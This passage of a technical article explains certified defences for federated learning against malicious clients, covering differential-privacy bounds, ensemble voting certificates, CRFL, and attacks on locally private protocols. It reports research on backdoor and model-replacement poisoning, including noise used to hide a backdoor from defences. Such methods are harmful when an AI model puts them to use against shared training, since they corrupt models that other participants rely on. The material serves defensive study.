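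The model lost little accuracy in this experiment, still reaching 97% on ordinary inputs, but it only had to tell a 0 from a 1. The best budgets were tighter on harder tasks, which means more noise. They were about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and 0.22 for judging tweets. For the aeroplanes and birds, the researchers also started from a model they had trained without privacy on other photographs. Reducing ε helps only up to a point, because too much noise lowers the model's confidence and brings F_A and F_B closer together.

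Label skew has the same effect. The theorem holds for any class mix, but the number of clients it covers fell as Xie and colleagues made the data more uneven, because the models became less accurate and less confident. An insider therefore benefits from the damage that everyone's uneven data do to the model, even though its own unusual data give it no advantage in this proof.

The certificates also take a lot of computation, because F_A and F_B are averages over training runs. The main experiments used 1,000 trained models to estimate them. Each extra model uses more of the privacy budget. In one calculation for the aeroplane task, certifying up to four clients with 80% confidence required a total ε of 10.15.

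Xie and colleagues prove a second result that does not depend on the model's confidence. One malicious client cannot reduce the model's average loss on the attacker's goal, for example on triggered images with the false label, below about e^(−ε) times its original value. At ε = 0.63 that factor is 0.53, so one insider can at most roughly halve the loss. This guarantee always improves as ε shrinks. In their experiments, the bound was close to the damage real attacks did when few clients were malicious, and looser when many were.

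### Voting among models that the insider never touched

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) describes another kind of certificate, which needs no noise. The method trains many separate models, each on a small random subset of the clients, and combines their predictions on each input by vote. An insider can corrupt only the models trained on subsets that include it.

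Let n be the number of clients, k the number in each subset, and m the number of malicious clients. If p_y and p_z are the shares of models that vote for the winning label and the runner-up, the winner cannot change as long as

$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of subsets without a malicious client. In the worst case, every model trained on a subset with a malicious client switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by twice the share of those models. With one insider, the winner therefore needs a lead of more than 2k/n. For 1,000 clients and ten per subset, that is more than 2 percentage points.

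The main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and that have a certificate for a given number of malicious clients. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack by that many clients. Cao and colleagues measured it on MNIST digits with 1,000 clients and on activity records from 30 smartphone users.

| Data | Clients | Clients per model | Models | Result |
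|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 88% certified accuracy with 20 malicious clients, 0% with 61 |
| Phone activity | 30 | 2 | 435 | 0% with 9 malicious clients |

Plain FedAvg has a certified accuracy of 0% with a single malicious client, since that client can set the average. The ensemble was less accurate than FedAvg when nobody attacked, because each of its models learns from fewer clients. Training each model on a larger subset of clients narrowed this gap but weakened the certificates. Under strong label skew, where each digit had a 90% chance of going to the group of clients assigned to its class, certified accuracy was still 83% with ten malicious clients.

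The follow-up paper, *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), includes a version that assigns each client to exactly one group, using a hash of its user ID, so one insider can change only one vote. With 500 groups, certified accuracy on digits was 81% when 100 of 1,000 clients were malicious. The earlier method, which used random subsets, could not certify any accuracy against that many. Each group has only about two clients, which may be enough to learn digits but would leave little data for a harder task.

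The certificate still holds if an insider is already in the federation when the operator counts the votes, because undoing the attack would change at most one group's vote. So if changing any one vote could not change the observed result, the federation would have given the same label without the attack.

Voting works poorly in small federations. With five hospitals and two per subset, there are ten models, and each hospital influences four of them. The guarantee requires the winner to lead by more than 80 percentage points, which means getting all ten votes. If each hospital trains alone, a vote of four to one is enough, but the hospitals no longer share anything during training.

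### A certificate for small triggers

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies predictions against backdoors of limited magnitude. During training, the server limits the size of the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote. The predicted label stays the same as long as the attacker's change to the training data is smaller than a radius computed for that input.

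This guarantee is much narrower than those of the voting certificates. *FLCert* points out that the proof covers one attack, in which all malicious clients train on backdoored data and send enlarged updates in the same round. A malicious client can change its data without limit, so even a single client can use an attack the proof does not cover. For example, an insider that relabels a whole class is not bound by a limit on trigger size.

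Accuracy also drops sharply when the trigger is large. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a strong backdoor and found that adding enough noise to cover the trigger could stop the attack, but with a huge loss of accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a later method of this kind and compares it with CRFL.

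### The same limit applies to honest clients

The bound that limits how well an insider can plant a false label for a class applies to every client, so it also limits how well an honest client can teach the correct label. For example, suppose the shared model recognises 5% of scans of a rare disease on average when trained without the hospital that has the federation's only such scans. At ε = 1, the inequality allows at most 13.6%, plus δ, when the hospital takes part, however good its data are.

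For recognition of a class to rise from 5% to 90%, the inequality requires at least ln(18)/ε honest clients that hold the class, again leaving out δ. That is three clients at ε = 1, five at ε = 0.63 and 29 at ε = 0.1. A real training run would probably need more. These minimums follow from the definition, so a better training algorithm could not lower them.

The cap and the noise can keep the model from learning a rare class while it still learns common ones. If only one client in a round holds a class, its push towards learning that class has a length of at most S, and the noise in the same direction has a typical size of σS. If 100 clients hold the class and push the same way, their combined push can reach 100S against the same noise. The cap also tends to shorten the sole holder's update more, since the shared model fits its data badly and its update is long.

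Voting has an equivalent drawback. With 1,000 clients and a vote among models trained on every possible subset of ten, 66 malicious clients cannot overturn a unanimous result, but 67 might. (The measured limit was 61 because the experiment sampled only 500 subsets.) For the same reason, at least 67 honest clients must hold a class before more than half of the models have seen it. If fewer do, and the models that have not seen the class agree on a wrong label, the ensemble always gets it wrong.

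Certified accuracy, like main-task accuracy, can stay high when the model does poorly on a rare class. Showing this would require reporting accuracy for each class at each ε, along with the number of clients that hold that class.

### Why a few hospitals need more noise

For the same σ, the noise on each parameter of the averaged update is σS/m, so a round with five hospitals has 200 times as much noise as a round with 1,000 phones. The hospitals also take part repeatedly, and a client that joins T rounds needs √T times as much noise per round as one that joins a single round.

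Suppose the target is ε = 1 with δ = 0.00001. If each of a million phones takes part once, in rounds of 1,000, the server needs a σ of about 3.7, and the noise on each parameter of the average is 0.0037S. If five hospitals all train for 50 rounds, the server needs a σ of about 26, and the noise on each parameter is 5.3S. Training would fail with that much noise, because the average update across all parameters can be no longer than S. A small federation is therefore unlikely to get both a strong client-level guarantee and a useful model.

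Xie and colleagues describe a weaker form, instance-level privacy, as more suitable for federations of organisations. It hides any single training example instead of a whole client. That may be the right protection for a patient, but a malicious hospital can poison thousands of scans. At ε of about 0.4 on digits, the client-level method certified predictions against about five malicious clients, and the instance-level method against about 12 poisoned images. The comparison is approximate because the first federation had 200 clients and the second had ten, and elsewhere the paper puts the maximum at any ε at about four clients. The instance-level certificate also assumes that malicious clients run the prescribed training code and tamper only with their data.

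### When the clients add the noise themselves

Under client-level differential privacy as described above, clients must trust the server because it sees every update before adding noise. Local differential privacy removes that requirement but reduces accuracy more. If 1,000 clients each add as much noise as the server would have added once, the total noise is about 32 times (√1,000) as large.

Local privacy protects a client's data from the server, but an insider can still attack the model. The insider controls its own device and can leave out the noise. Even if it adds the noise, the guarantee limits only what others can learn from its message and does not limit how the message affects the average. Two of the three protocols that Wang, Tong and colleagues attacked add noise to the training gradients, which protects single examples but does not hide a client's whole dataset.

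In the tests without a robust rule, two of 20 clients were malicious and the data were almost evenly split. The attackers used a form of model replacement with a scaling factor of 10 to install a harmful model, and they used their own data to estimate the honest clients' updates. The table gives error rates. Random guessing among the ten classes would give an error rate of 90%.

| Protocol | Data | No attack | Attackers apply the noise | Attackers skip the noise |
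|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD | Digits | 5.2% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| LDPSGD | CIFAR-10 | 36.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| PrivateFL | CIFAR-10 | 37.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| LDP-FL | Digits | 11.3% | 89.1% | 87.2% |
| LDP-FL | CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 86.0% | 84.8% |

The CIFAR-10 rows use ResNet18. The noise hardly weakened the attack. A lone attacker would need a factor of 20 instead of 10, which these protocols don't prevent, although the researchers did not test that case.

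Robust rules helped, but one or two clients were sometimes still enough for an attack to succeed. Under Multi-Krum, the attack on LDP-FL became effective at around 5% of clients, or one in 20, for a small network on CIFAR-10. At an ε of 0.75, one or two malicious clients in 20 could severely damage the other two protocols despite a robust rule. As in the tests of skew, these attackers relied on updates intercepted from honest clients.

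Stronger local privacy made LDP-FL easier to attack, whereas under client-level privacy a smaller ε tightens the limit on an insider. The extra noise makes honest updates less informative but does not hinder a cheating attacker as much. LDP-FL trained stably at an ε of 0.674, but at 0.673 the noise kept it from converging.

Noise that clients add to their updates can also hide an attack from the server. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six published backdoor defences on federations whose clients add noise to protect single examples. Several defences could pick out malicious clients that skipped the noise. When the malicious clients added it too, the defences discarded honest and malicious updates almost indiscriminately, but the noise also weakened the backdoor. Their own attack avoids this weakening by having malicious clients add fake noise that cancels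 out in the average. It needs at least two malicious clients in the same round, so a lone insider that uses noise to hide must accept a weaker backdoor.
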